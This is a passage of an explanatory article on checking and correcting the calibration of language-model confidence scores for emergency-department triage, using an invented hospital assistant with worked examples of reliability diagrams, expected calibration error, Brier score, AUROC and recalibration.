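# Calibrating language-model confidence scores against real outcomes in clinical decisions

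## What a confidence score is

A confidence score is a computer system's estimate of the chance that its answer is correct, given as a number from 0 to 1 or from 0 to 100. Large language models, the text-generating programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can supply one on request. A clinician who asks for a diagnosis, a next test or a level of urgency can get a reply that ends with "90% confident". The score helps only if it matches how often the system is right. Statisticians call this match calibration, and checking it requires comparing many scores with what happened to the patients.

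### An invented assistant in an emergency department

Suppose a hospital puts a language-model assistant at the front desk of its emergency department to help with triage, the first assessment on arrival, in which staff decide how urgently each patient needs care. The hospital, the assistant and all their numbers are invented. The assistant has two labels, "emergency" and "can wait". Real triage scales are finer. The Emergency Severity Index, which *Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?* describes as widely adopted, has five levels. A nurse enters the patient's complaint, history and vital signs, such as pulse and blood pressure, and the assistant prints a label, a few lines of reasons and a confidence score.

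A nurse or doctor then decides. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls this "human in the loop", meaning that people keep the authority to decide because they review and approve an action before anyone carries it out. The staff can overrule the label, but on a busy evening they cannot examine every patient as thoroughly as they would without it, so the score will probably influence who gets a second look. Abdominal pain, nausea and chest discomfort are among the most common reasons for coming to an emergency department, as *Evaluation of Nurse‐Led Triage in the Emergency Department* notes. The second look matters because a few conditions, such as septic shock or a clot in the lung, are far more likely to kill. The error of giving a patient a lower urgency than the condition requires is called under-triage.

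Suppose a 61-year-old man arrives with nausea and upper abdominal discomfort that began after dinner. His pulse and blood pressure are normal. The assistant prints "can wait", cites the normal vital signs and the link with the meal, and adds "95%". What must that number mean for the nurse to rely on it?

The 95% has to be a claim about a group. Of all the cases in which the assistant printed 95%, the label should have been right in 95 of every 100. The patient's case alone cannot confirm or refute that claim, because he either can safely wait or cannot. If he turns out to have a heart attack, which can feel like indigestion, the nurse cannot tell from his case whether he was one of the rare exceptions that the 95% allowed for or whether the number was far too high all along. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration*, also read the output of medical risk models as claims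 about groups: among patients with an estimated risk of 10%, 10 in 100 should have or develop the condition.

If the claim holds, the nurse knows she is accepting one wrong label in twenty. If only 80 of those 100 labels were right, she is accepting one in five, four times as many errors as the score implied. Scores are overconfident when they are higher than the accuracy that goes with them. Even if the 95% is accurate, she still has to decide whether to act on the label, since one error in twenty may be tolerable for sore ankles and intolerable for a possible heart attack. *A Critical Methodological Review of Clinical Scores*, which covers tools for diagnosing appendicitis in children, distinguishes whether a probability matches the observed frequency from where to set the cut-off for acting on it.

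### Accuracy, calibration and discrimination

Accuracy is the share of answers that are correct, and a system can be accurate without giving any scores. Calibration is how closely the scores match the share of answers that are correct, so 80% of the answers with a score of 0.8 should be correct. In *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models*, Boie, Reis and colleagues (2026) describe the difference between accuracy and calibration as the difference between "being right" and "knowing you are right". Discrimination is how well the scores rank correct answers above wrong ones, regardless of how high or low the scores are overall.

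A system can be well calibrated and still be useless for picking out errors. Imagine a triage system that gives every answer a confidence score of 76% and is right for 76 patients in 100. Its calibration is perfect because the score matches the share of correct answers. But the 24 patients with wrong labels have the same score as everyone else, so a nurse with time to recheck ten cases might as well choose them at random.

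Suppose the system keeps the same labels but prints 99% beside each of the 76 correct ones and 98% beside each of the 24 wrong ones. Discrimination is now perfect, because every correct answer ranks above every wrong one, and anyone who noticed the pattern could find all the errors. But calibration is very poor. A nurse who took the 98% at face value would expect two errors in 100 such cases, when in fact all of them are errors. *Better Discrimination, Unchanged Practice*, a review of risk models in heart surgery, explains that a model may similarly separate patients perfectly and still give probabilities that are uniformly too high or too low.

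High accuracy does not guarantee good calibration or discrimination. A system that is right for 95 patients in 100 but reports 60% confidence every time is accurate, but its scores are too low and do not distinguish correct labels from wrong ones. Staff who relied on those scores would recheck many correct labels.

A hospital would prefer a system more like this one, which is also right for 76 patients in 100 but does not give them all the same score. It prints 90% for 60 of them, of whom 54 have the correct label, and 55% for the other 40, of whom 22 do. Both scores match the results, so the system is as well calibrated as the one that always printed 76%, but most of its errors are now among the patients with the lower score. A nurse who rechecks those 40 patients will come across 18 of the 24 wrong labels. The other six are among the 60 patients marked 90%, which matches the 10% error rate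 that score implies.

### How a language model produces an answer

Hospitals computed probabilities long before language models existed, and comparing the older tools with the newer ones shows what the newer ones lack. *Technological Integration in Triage With AI and Machine Learning* (Ashour and El-Banna, 2026) reviews studies of triage tools going back to 2010, including models that predict a specific event such as critical illness or hospital admission. Developers build such a risk model by collecting the records of many past patients, including what happened to each, and fitting a relation between the measurements and the event. For a new patient, the model returns a single number, the estimated chance of that event.

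A clinical prediction model's risk estimate may be inaccurate. Van Calster and colleagues point out that a model developed where a disease is common tends to overestimate the risk where it is rarer. But developers fit these models to patients' outcomes, so the estimate is at least about the outcome of interest, and anyone can check it against further outcomes.

A language model instead computes probabilities for tokens, which are words or fragments of words. *Adding LLMs to the psycholinguistic norming toolbox* explains that common words tend to need fewer tokens than rare ones. For example, "wait" might be one token and "cholecystitis", an inflamed gallbladder, several. Given a stretch of text, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. After "This patient can", the token "wait" might get a high probability and "sing" a very low one. The software picks one token,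 often with an element of chance, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. It repeats this until it has produced the whole reply, including the label and the reasons.

The model learns its probabilities in training, which starts with predicting the next token across enormous amounts of text. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) stresses that this text isn't labeled true or false, and that the model learns to approximate the fluent language in it. A large model rarely misspells words, because spelling follows regular patterns, but it can write a well-formed, false sentence about a fact that follows no pattern, such as the birthday of someone's pet. Patients' histories contain many facts that nobody could guess from general patterns, such as an allergy or last month's operation.

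Developers then train the model further, and this stage does take correctness into account. Bengio and colleagues describe methods that reward a model for answers people prefer, or for answers that a program can verify, as in mathematics and computer code. This training changes which answers the model tends to write, but it does not by itself give each answer a tested probability of being right, and it may encourage bluffing. OpenAI argues that tests that count only correct answers favour guessing over "I don't know", because only a guess can earn a point.

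Many current models also write a reasoning trace before the answer, which Bengio and colleagues call by its common name, "chain of thought". For the man of 61, the trace might list possible causes of his discomfort, mention his normal pulse, discuss the heart, and end with indigestion. Working through a problem in steps often improves the answer, and the trace can give a reader some idea of how the model reached it. But the model generates the trace by the same loop as the rest of its text. *Uncertainty estimation in diagnosis generation from large language models* (Gao, Myers and colleagues, 2025) cautions that what a model writes does not always reflect its underlying knowledge or reasoning. A tidy trace is therefore weak evidence that the final label is correct.

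The simplest way to get a score such as "95%" is for the hospital's software to ask the model to rate its own answer from 0 to 100. The model then generates "95" as it would any other token. This is a stated confidence. Boie and colleagues warn that it is not a standardized internal measure, since models differ in how they express certainty, and one model's 95 may not mean the same as another's. Developers can also derive a score from the token probabilities, or from how often repeated runs agree. A score from any of these methods can be trusted as the chance of being correct only after someone has compared the method's scores with actual results.

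### The reasoning path

The reasoning path is the whole process that produces what the nurse sees on her screen. It begins with the prompt, the text that goes into the model, which contains her notes on the patient and standing instructions from whoever built the assistant. The assistant may then look up documents, such as a hospital guideline or an old discharge letter, and add passages from them to the prompt, which is called retrieval-augmented generation. It may also make tool calls, which are requests to other software, for instance to fetch a blood result or calculate a dose. The reasoning trace is also part of the path. So is the model version, because a supplier can replace it without changing how the screen looks.

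Each part can go wrong separately. In *Uncertainty Quantification and Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) trace some uncertainty to the prompt, which may be too vague for even a perfect model to settle on one answer, and some to the steps of reasoning or retrieval, where doubt at any step can lead to a wrong result. If the nurse types "took his tablets" and the man has both antacids and heart medication at home, more computation cannot reveal which tablets she meant. The assistant might also retrieve the guideline on indigestion for him and, an hour later, the guideline on chest pain for a similar patient. The screen could show "can wait, 95%" for both men, although the two answers rest on different documents and different reasoning. The nurse cannot tell from the number whether it is equally trustworthy in both cases.

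### Three claims that one number can seem to make

A percentage beside a medical answer invites several readings, and they can differ widely for the same patient.

On one reading, a high confidence score means that the model assigns a high probability to the answer's tokens, given the prompt. *Confidence over Time* (2026) distinguishes this probability from correctness, a yes-or-no property that somebody has to establish by a rule suited to the task. The two can diverge for reasons unrelated to medicine. "Can wait", "not urgent" and "safe to sit in the waiting room" all express the same judgement. If the model is free to choose its wording, the probability is split among them, so each phrase may have a low probability even when their combined probability is high. The probability of a passage is also the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so a long explanation can have a tiny probability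 even if it is entirely correct.

A confidence score can also be read as the probability that the answer is correct. This is what the score is supposed to mean, and calibration tests it by checking, for example, whether 95% of the labels with a score of 95% were right.

Clinicians may be most inclined to read a confidence score as the probability that the patient has the condition, because they work with such probabilities every day. Before ordering a test, a doctor estimates the pre-test probability, the chance that the patient has the disease given what is known so far, and revises it when the result arrives. Gao and colleagues note that when a model suggests pneumonia, a 20% chance of the disease has very different implications from a 90% chance. They also observe that language models give probabilities over sequences of tokens, not over clinical outcomes. Treating a token probability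 as the probability of a clinical outcome therefore needs its own justification.

The assistant's two labels make it easy to confuse the chance that its answer is correct with the chance that the patient has a particular condition. This does no harm if "can wait" has a 95% chance of being correct, because the patient then has a 5% chance of being an emergency. But if the assistant prints "emergency, 95%" for a woman with chest pain, the label may well be correct because chest pain like hers calls for an immediate heart tracing, whatever the tracing shows. Her chance of a heart attack might be one in ten. A doctor who takes the 95% for the probability of a heart attack has misread the score badly, even if its calibration is perfect. Whether the label counts as correct depends on whether the hospital defines "emergency" as needing the tracing or having a heart attack.

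## Choosing the outcome the score is checked against

A hospital can check a score only after it has decided which event makes an answer correct.

In *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026) show that how well a model appears to identify emergencies can depend on how an emergency is defined. They asked six language models, each at three reasoning settings, for the probability that the patient in a written case needed emergency care. The narrow definition counted only patients whom physicians unambiguously wanted in an emergency department, who made up 64 of 576 cases. The broad definition added patients who needed urgent attention but might have seen a doctor within a day or two instead, for a total of 640 emergencies in 1,248 cases. The AUROC, here the chance that a randomly chosen emergency gets a higher probability than a randomly chosen non-emergency,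 was 0.95 to 1 under the narrow definition and 0.86 to 0.94 under the broad one. Some of that drop probably comes from the cases rather than the definition, because the first set left out borderline patients.

The wording of the question can also matter. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) audits models that return probabilities over fixed options. The models were asked whether a patient required immediate care, and the answer key counted only the top level of the Emergency Severity Index as immediate. Five configurations each got exactly 200 of 300 cases right. Another model had a calibration error of only 0.025, but it answered "no" for 85% of the cases and missed two thirds of the top-level emergencies.

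### From the answer key to the patient

The easiest outcome to obtain is the answer key of a medical examination. The key already exists, so checking ten thousand answers takes little beyond computing time. But no real patient is involved, and an exam question usually contains the information needed to answer it, which a triage note may not. *Decision and System One models in rheumatology* (2026) found that calibration on examination questions differed from calibration on case descriptions in the same specialty, although the comparison is rough because there were only 52 case descriptions.

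A panel of clinicians can label real cases instead. Wong and Wong (2026), in *Multi-Evidence Clinical Reasoning With Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Emergency Triage*, tested a language-model system on 236 visits to a Hong Kong emergency department. Two nurses, each with more than ten years of emergency experience, labelled every case from the information available at triage, and a third settled their disagreements. This required at least 472 readings by senior staff, and the labels don't reflect what happened to the patients afterwards.

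Using the triage level that staff recorded at the time saves this work, and *Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?* did so for 39,375 patients. But if a system spots an emergency that the staff missed, it is marked wrong. This could easily have happened in Hong Kong, where 130 patients turned out to need hospital care or substantial treatment. The system put 124 of them in the three most urgent levels, and the nurses who originally saw them put 117 there.

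The final diagnosis is also in the record, usually as a billing code. These codes are imprecise, and the more careful alternative is to pay physicians to determine the diagnosis from the charts. Even a correct diagnosis may come too late to be a fair test of triage. *Beyond Acuity Accuracy* (2026) excluded diagnoses from its automated evaluation because the labels in its hospital database may include conditions that doctors identified only during the later admission.

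Admission to a ward or to intensive care is easy to collect as an outcome because the hospital records when it happens. But staff decide whom to admit, and their decision can depend on free beds or on whether anyone is at home to look after the patient. *The Disconnect Between Development and Intended Use of Clinical Prediction Models* explains that Covid-19 models predicting "death or ICU" give a high risk both to patients who are about to die and to the kind of patients hospitals were already prioritizing for intensive care.

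Death and deterioration are the outcomes closest to what triage is meant to prevent, but they are hard to study because they are rare and some patients deteriorate at home or in another hospital. Wong and Wong looked for unplanned transfers to intensive care within 72 hours of admission to a ward, return visits within 72 hours that ended in admission, and deaths within seven days. They also defined a top tier of severity, which included dangerously abnormal vital signs and emergency surgery. Only 13 of the 226 patients with follow-up were in that tier, too few to judge reliably whether a 95% score should have been 90%.

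### Agreeing with the panel and missing the illness

Suppose an assistant labels 100 patients "can wait" with 95% confidence each. A panel of nurses reads the same triage notes and agrees with 95 of the labels, so the score is perfectly calibrated against the panel's judgment.

The hospital finds out what happened to all 100 patients over the following week. Four of the five patients the panel would have called emergencies were seriously ill, and so were eight of the 95 whom the panel also thought could wait. The assistant's label was therefore wrong for 12 patients, and the score should have been 88%. The nurses could not have caught the eight errors among the 95, because they read the same notes as the assistant and the notes contained no sign of the illness.

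The Hong Kong data contain a real example of this pattern. In the run that Wong and Wong analysed in detail, the panel agreed with every "nonurgent" label the system gave, but six of the 83 nonurgent patients with follow-up later needed hospital admission or substantial treatment such as intravenous drugs. Some of these six labels may still have been right, because none of the patients had a life-threatening course and a patient who needs a drip may be able to wait two hours for it. Checking labels against outcomes can therefore catch mistakes that a panel misses while also counting some correct labels as wrong.

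### Checking a probability against a diagnosis

If a hospital wants a score that gives the pre-test probability of a disease, the outcome has to be the diagnosis. Gao and colleagues tested whether language models could estimate this probability, using the records of 660 patients at a large American medical centre. Physicians had reviewed the charts and found sepsis in 43% of the patients, an abnormal heart rhythm in 16% and congestive heart failure in 11%. Two open models, Mistral-7B-Instruct and Llama3-70B-chat, received each patient's age, vital signs and laboratory values as text.

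The researchers extracted a probability in three ways. First, they asked the model how likely the disease was and took the percentage it wrote. Second, they asked it a question with the options "A. Yes" and "B. No" and turned its internal scores for the two answers into a probability. Third, they trained a conventional classifier on the model's embeddings, the lists of numbers by which it represents a text internally, using the patients' diagnoses. For comparison, they trained the same kind of classifier on the raw measurements.

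The average AUROC was 0.51 for the written percentages and 0.50 for the yes-or-no probabilities, so both ranked patients about as well as chance. The yes-or-no probabilities ranged only from 0.323 to 0.337. The table gives the expected calibration error, which is the average gap between the predicted probability and the observed frequency. Where there are two figures, the first is for Mistral and the second for Llama.

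| Source of the probability | Sepsis | Abnormal rhythm | Heart failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written percentage | 0.27, 0.28 | 0.43, 0.25 | 0.59, 0.77 |
| Yes-or-no probability | 0.07, 0.07 | 0.18, 0.21 | 0.21, 0.25 |
| Classifier on embeddings | 0.09, 0.11 | 0.06, 0.05 | 0.13, 0.07 |
| Classifier on raw measurements | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.10 |

The yes-or-no probabilities look best for sepsis because they stay near 0.33, which happens to be fairly close to the 43% of patients who had sepsis. That is far from the 11% rate of a less common disease, so the error mostly reflects how common each disease was. The written percentages were also unstable. Adding the patient's sex to the text cut Llama's error for heart failure from 0.77 to 0.01, probably because Llama switched from giving nearly everyone a high chance to giving nearly everyone a low one.

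Both models are several generations old, and their input included no symptoms or doctors' notes. The 2026 models that Yamin and colleagues tested ranked patients far better, though on written cases rather than hospital records. Most were still poorly calibrated.

Clinicians' estimates can't substitute for the diagnosis when checking a model's confidence scores. In *Artificial Intelligence vs Clinician Performance in Estimating Probabilities of Diagnoses*, the reference range for the chance of pneumonia before testing was 25% to 42%. The median estimate was 80% among clinicians and 72% from a language model. Compared with the clinicians' estimate, the model's would have seemed slightly low, even though it was far above the reference range.

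### Patients nobody investigated

Patients get a confirmed diagnosis only if someone investigates. If the 61-year-old man goes home with antacids and no blood test for heart damage, his record will list indigestion whether or not he had a heart attack.

Statisticians call the resulting distortion verification bias. *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies* explains that patients with a positive result are often more likely to get the definitive test, and that leaving out untested patients makes a tool's sensitivity, the share of ill patients it catches, look too high. For example, a tool might catch 80 of 100 heart attacks. If all 80 of those patients get the definitive test but only two of the 20 it missed do, the records show 82 heart attacks, of which the tool caught 80. Its sensitivity then appears to be 98% instead of 80%.

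When some patients don't have the definitive test, researchers sometimes use a weaker check for them. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* cites a study of lung scans for blood clots in which 57 of 131 patients with normal or nearly normal scans had the definitive test. For the other 74, the investigators relied on finding no evidence of a clot during follow-up, which might miss a small clot that dissolved by itself.

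Sometimes the correct answer can no longer be recovered. *CliniCARE-Bench* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) had 16 AI systems investigate 750 cases drawn from real hospital records and allowed "lack of data" as a verdict. In one case, a patient with liver disease became confused. The most dangerous possible trigger was an infection of the abdominal fluid, but nobody sampled the fluid before the admission ended. Thirteen of the 16 systems still gave a definite verdict, some with 100% confidence.

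A confidence score's apparent accuracy depends on how the hospital counts patients it never investigated. Counting them all as correct "can wait" labels makes the assistant look too accurate. Dropping them leaves mainly patients someone was worried enough to test, so the assistant may look worse than it is. A better approach is to investigate a random sample of the patients the system labeled "can wait". In *Operational performance of the 2023 World Heart Federation screening criteria*, every child who screened positive for rheumatic heart disease had a confirmatory scan, and so did a random sample of those who screened negative. The researchers then estimated the missing results statistically. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* reports that such estimates fail when missed cases are few, as they will be in any reasonably good triage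 system.

### Treatment that prevents the outcome

Suppose the assistant prints "emergency, 90%" for a woman with early sepsis. She gets antibiotics within the hour and goes home well three days later. If the score is checked against whether she deteriorated, the label counts as wrong, even though it may have prompted the treatment that led to her recovery. *Accounting for treatment use when validating a prognostic model* explains that effective treatment lowers the number of events, so a model that correctly predicts what would happen without treatment appears to overestimate the risk.

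Good calibration after launch doesn't prove benefit either. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2023) proves that if a model is calibrated both before and after doctors start using it, it has not improved their treatment decisions. Either they treat patients as before, or they have changed treatment only where it makes no difference. A useful warning changes patients' outcomes, so the original probabilities no longer match them.

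A hospital can partly avoid the problem by treating the need for urgent treatment as an outcome, so that the woman counts as an emergency because she received antibiotics. But this outcome, like admission, depends on what doctors chose to do.

### Clinicians who disagree, and labels that are wrong

Clinicians often disagree about the same case. Chatrath and colleagues report 80% agreement on 25 CliniCARE-Bench cases that two clinicians judged separately. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect, was 0.69.

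Most of the benchmark's reference verdicts came from a majority vote of three AI systems. In a sample of 70 cases, the majority verdict matched a clinician's in 64: all 46 where the three systems agreed and 18 of the 24 where one differed. These figures are probably somewhat too high, because the clinicians read the systems' reports instead of searching the patient's record, so they were unlikely to notice evidence that all three systems had missed.

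Disagreement over the labels limits what any calibration check can show. If the assistant is right for 95% of patients but a random 10% of the labels are wrong, its answers will match only about 86% of the labels, so its accurate 95% score will look overconfident.

Labels can also be systematically wrong. Cortico Health Technologies' *MedSafe-Dx v0.3* (2026) is a benchmark that uses synthetic patients to test whether language models refer the right patients for urgent care. Its original labels relied on a fixed severity for each disease. After clinicians noticed that many supposedly wrong answers looked reasonable, the developers audited 150 cases against a new reference based on the medical literature. The old labels differed from the reference in 37 of the 142 cases for which it gave an answer.

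The fixed severity was the cause in 25 of the 37. Anaemia, for example, counted as benign even in a patient who took a blood thinner and had black stools, a sign of internal bleeding. This badly distorted the models' results. Of the 156 answers scored as full misses under the old labels, only 89 were unsafe under the new reference. The new reference also has weaknesses, because two AI models that the benchmark ranks wrote the reviews, and the developers settled the disagreements.

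Dropping disputed cases keeps the labels clean but makes the test easier. *Native Probability Outputs for Clinical Triage* (You, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) left out 29 of 482 conversations for which the physicians had no single majority view. In the MedSafe-Dx audit, 27% of model answers were unsafe according to the reference on cases excluded under the new rules, compared with 15% on the cases kept.

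### Writing the outcome down

The invented hospital has 1,000 past cases for testing its assistant. Before anyone looks at the scores, the hospital should write down what will count as a correct label.

A patient might count as an emergency if, within 72 hours of arrival, they died, had emergency surgery, went to intensive care unexpectedly, or needed a treatment from an agreed list of those that are dangerous to delay. Including these treatments counts a patient with sepsis without counting everyone who was admitted. The time limit matters because a stroke five weeks later is little evidence of whether the patient could have waited on the evening they arrived.

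Two clinicians should judge each case from the later record without seeing the assistant's label or score. A third should settle disagreements, and the hospital should report how often the first two disagreed. The cases should be all arrivals in a stated period, or a random sample of them, including people who went home without tests. For patients marked "can wait", the hospital should also search other hospitals' records and the death register, since its own files won't show a heart attack treated elsewhere.

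Some outcomes will still be missing. Wong and Wong had no outcomes for 10 of their 236 patients, who had left without being seen, and excluded them from the outcome analysis. A simple safeguard is to calculate accuracy twice, counting the labels of all missing cases first as correct and then as wrong. Suppose 100 patients have the label "can wait, 95%", and the hospital can trace 90 of them, four of whom were emergencies. The accuracy is then between 86% and 96%, so the hospital can't yet tell whether the 95% is right.

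## Measuring calibration and correcting the score

Suppose the hypothetical hospital has established the outcome of all 1,000 past cases and compares these outcomes with the assistant's confidence scores. To keep the arithmetic short, we assume the assistant gave only three different scores.

| Score | Cases | Correct | Wrong | Accuracy | Score minus accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 400 | 352 | 48 | 0.88 | 0.07 |
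| 0.80 | 400 | 288 | 112 | 0.72 | 0.08 |
| 0.60 | 200 | 120 | 80 | 0.60 | 0 |
| All | 1,000 | 760 | 240 | 0.76 | 0.06 |

The accuracy is 76%. The mean score is 0.4 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.80 + 0.2 × 0.60 = 0.82, so the assistant is overconfident by six percentage points on average. A nurse who trusted the 95% score would expect 20 wrong labels among the 400 patients who received it, but 48 were wrong.

### The reliability diagram

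A reliability diagram plots this comparison, with the score on the horizontal axis, accuracy on the vertical axis, and one point for each group of answers with similar scores. A perfectly calibrated system has all its points on the diagonal, where accuracy equals score. Points below the diagonal indicate overconfidence, and points above it indicate scores that are too low. The assistant's point for 0.60 is on the diagonal, but its points for 0.80 and 0.95 are below it, at 0.72 and 0.88.

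*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) points out that the diagram doesn't show how many cases each point represents. The number matters because a small group can land on or off the diagonal by luck. With 352 correct labels out of 400, the true accuracy is probably between 85% and 91%, so luck is unlikely to explain the gap from 95%. With 120 out of 200, it is probably between 53% and 67%, so the score of 0.60 could be several points off even though it looks perfect.

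Van Calster and colleagues cite a suggested minimum of 200 patients with the event and 200 without it for a precise calibration curve. If the event is a wrong label, the hospital has 240 patients with the event, which is barely enough.

### Expected calibration error

The expected calibration error, or ECE, reduces the diagram to one number. It is the average gap between score and accuracy, with each group weighted by its number of cases:

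ECE = Σ (cases in group ÷ all cases) × |accuracy of group − mean score of group|

For the assistant, this is 0.4 × 0.07 + 0.4 × 0.08 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.060. An average can hide a large gap in one group, so for high-risk uses Guo and colleagues also describe the maximum calibration error, which is the largest gap in any group, here 0.08.

A system that is always right but always reports 90% confidence has an ECE of 0.10, so ECE is not an error rate. Boie and colleagues treat it as one when they write that an ECE of 0.10 translates into confidently wrong recommendations in at least one in ten decisions.

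A low ECE doesn't show that the scores are informative either. If the assistant printed 0.76 for everyone, its ECE would fall from 0.060 to zero. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) also reports a measure of discrimination for this reason.

The ECE also depends on how the analyst groups the scores. Suppose 100 answers have a score of 0.85 and 75 of them are correct, while another 100 have a score of 0.75 and 85 are correct. In separate groups, each group's score differs from its accuracy by 0.10, so the ECE is 0.10. In one group, the mean score and the accuracy are both 0.80, so the ECE is zero. Guo and colleagues used 15 groups of equal width and other researchers often use ten, so ECEs from different papers are only roughly comparable.

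Very small groups can make a well-calibrated score look miscalibrated, because ECE counts every chance deviation as an error. Suppose 100 answers each have a 90% chance of being correct and a score of 0.90. If the analyst splits them into four groups of 25, chance alone will produce an ECE of about 0.05.

Boie and colleagues tested six commercial models from 2024 and 2025 on 100 examination questions in each of 20 medical specialties. The models' mean ECE ranged from 0.060 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 0.127 for GPT-4o. By specialty, it ranged from 0.041 for skin diseases to 0.141 for social and preventive medicine. With so few questions per specialty, the lowest figure may be mostly due to chance, but 0.141 is probably too high for chance to explain. A hospital that knew only a model's overall ECE would not know that the model's scores are much less trustworthy in some specialties.

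The assistant's 88% accuracy among its 400 top-scored cases is also an average, and those cases could include one kind of reasoning path that is almost always right and another that often fails.

### Calibration intercept and slope

Medical statisticians often describe miscalibration with a fitted line instead of groups. They first convert each probability into its logit, the natural logarithm of the odds:

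logit(p) = ln(p ÷ (1 − p))

The logit is 0 for a probability of 0.5, 1.39 for 0.80 and 2.94 for 0.95. It stretches the scale near 0 and 1, where a small change in probability is a large change in the odds. For example, a score of 0.95 means odds of 19 to 1, whereas an accuracy of 0.88 means odds of only about 7 to 1. The line is:

logit(chance of being correct) = intercept + slope × logit(score)

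Perfect calibration gives an intercept of 0 and a slope of 1. A slope below 1 means that the high scores are too high and the low scores are too low. The assistant's slope is 0.63.

The intercept shows whether the scores are too high or too low on average only if the analyst fixes the slope at 1. With the slope fixed, the assistant's intercept is −0.42, which correctly indicates that its scores are too high. If the analyst fits the slope and intercept together, the intercept is 0.11. *Interpretable and Calibrated Classification of Clinical Data Using Supervised Feature Binarization* fits them together and interprets a positive intercept as a sign that probabilities are too low, which would be wrong for the assistant.

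Van Calster and colleagues describe a clinical model with the same slope. Its developers used data from 5,677 patients with chest pain to predict narrowed coronary arteries. When other researchers tested it on 4,888 patients in Innsbruck, the slope was 0.63 and the intercept −1.04, so the predicted risks were too extreme and too high overall. Re-estimating the model's coefficients on the Innsbruck patients improved its calibration.

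The calibration intercept and slope describe a straight line, so they can miss miscalibration that follows a curve. Van Calster and colleagues warn that a model can have an intercept close to 0 and a slope close to 1 while its calibration curve is far from the diagonal. They still consider reporting only these two numbers defensible when a dataset is too small to estimate a detailed curve.

### The Brier score and its parts

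The Brier score is the average squared difference between the score s and the result y, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one:

Brier score = (1 ÷ N) × Σ (s − y)²

A correct label with a score of 0.95 adds 0.05² = 0.0025 to the sum, and a wrong one adds 0.95² = 0.9025. The 400 cases scored 0.95 add 352 × 0.0025 + 48 × 0.9025 = 44.2. The cases scored 0.80 add 288 × 0.04 + 112 × 0.64 = 83.2, and those scored 0.60 add 120 × 0.16 + 80 × 0.36 = 48.0. The total is 175.4, and dividing it by the 1,000 cases gives a Brier score of 0.175.

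That number mixes calibration with discrimination, but a standard formula separates them. Tang and Chen (2026), in *OmniMed-Jev*, use it for medical image models:

Brier score = calibration part − discrimination part + uncertainty

The calibration part is the weighted average of the squared gaps between each group's score and its accuracy. For the assistant, it is 0.4 × 0.07² + 0.4 × 0.08² + 0.2 × 0² = 0.0045. The discrimination part is the weighted average of the squared gaps between each group's accuracy and the overall 76%, which is 0.4 × 0.12² + 0.4 × 0.04² + 0.2 × 0.16² = 0.0115. The uncertainty depends only on the overall accuracy and is 0.76 × 0.24 = 0.1824. Together they give 0.0045 − 0.0115 + 0.1824 = 0.1754, the same as before.

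Almost all of the assistant's Brier score comes from the uncertainty term, so the Brier score is a poor way to compare systems that differ in accuracy or face different patients. A system that is right 99% of the time and always reports 99% confidence has an excellent Brier score of 0.0099, although its confidence scores can't help anyone find the errors.

Calibration can also improve while discrimination gets worse. Tang and Chen compared two versions of the same medical model, one that writes its answer as text and one that assigns a probability to every option. For findings on chest X-rays, the calibration part of the score fell from 0.1294 to 0.0010, a large improvement. The discrimination part, where higher is better, also fell, from 0.0776 to 0.0102. Some of that loss is probably harmless, since a system that is nearly always right has few errors to separate from its correct answers.

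### AUROC

AUROC measures discrimination alone. It is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half:

AUROC = (pairs the correct answer wins + ½ × tied pairs) ÷ all pairs

Pairing each of the assistant's 760 correct labels with each of its 240 wrong ones gives 182,400 pairs. The correct label has the higher score in 67,584 pairs that match the 352 correct labels at 0.95 with the 192 wrong labels at lower scores, and in another 23,040 that match the 288 correct labels at 0.80 with the 80 wrong ones at 0.60. The scores are equal in 58,752 pairs, which count as half each and add 29,376. The AUROC is 120,000 ÷ 182,400 = 0.66, slightly better than guessing.

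The formula's treatment of ties matters because language models tend to give the same few round numbers. Du, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence Calibration for Multimodal LLMs*, print a version that gives no credit for ties. Applied as printed to the assistant, it yields 0.50, which would make the scores look worthless.

AUROC depends on the order of the scores, not on how high they are. If the assistant printed 0.45, 0.30 and 0.10 instead of 0.95, 0.80 and 0.60, its AUROC would still be 0.66. Van Calster and colleagues give an example using two British models for the ten-year risk of heart disease and stroke, tested on two million patients. The AUROC was 0.771 for QRISK2 and 0.776 for a version of the Framingham model, so Framingham looked slightly better. But Framingham overestimated the risk. If treatment started at a predicted risk of 20%, it would have selected 206 of every 1,000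 men aged 35 to 74, compared with 110 for the well-calibrated QRISK2.

### Correcting the score

The hospital can't change how the assistant works, but it can replace each printed score with a better one. This is called recalibration, and the simplest method is grouping, also called histogram binning. The hospital looks up how often past labels with a given score were correct and prints that share instead. A score of 0.95 becomes 0.88, 0.80 becomes 0.72, and 0.60 stays the same. When scores take many different values, the hospital first sorts them into ranges and gives each range one new score.

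Isotonic regression is a more flexible form of grouping. It chooses the ranges and their new values together to minimise the squared error, without ever giving a higher old score a lower new one. The assistant's accuracy already rises with its scores, so the result is the same as for grouping. If only 55% of the labels scored 0.80 had been correct, they would have been less accurate than the labels scored 0.60. Isotonic regression would then merge the two groups and replace both scores with their joint accuracy of 57%.

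Platt scaling uses a formula with two numbers, A and B, and fits them to past cases:

logit(new score) = A × logit(old score) + B

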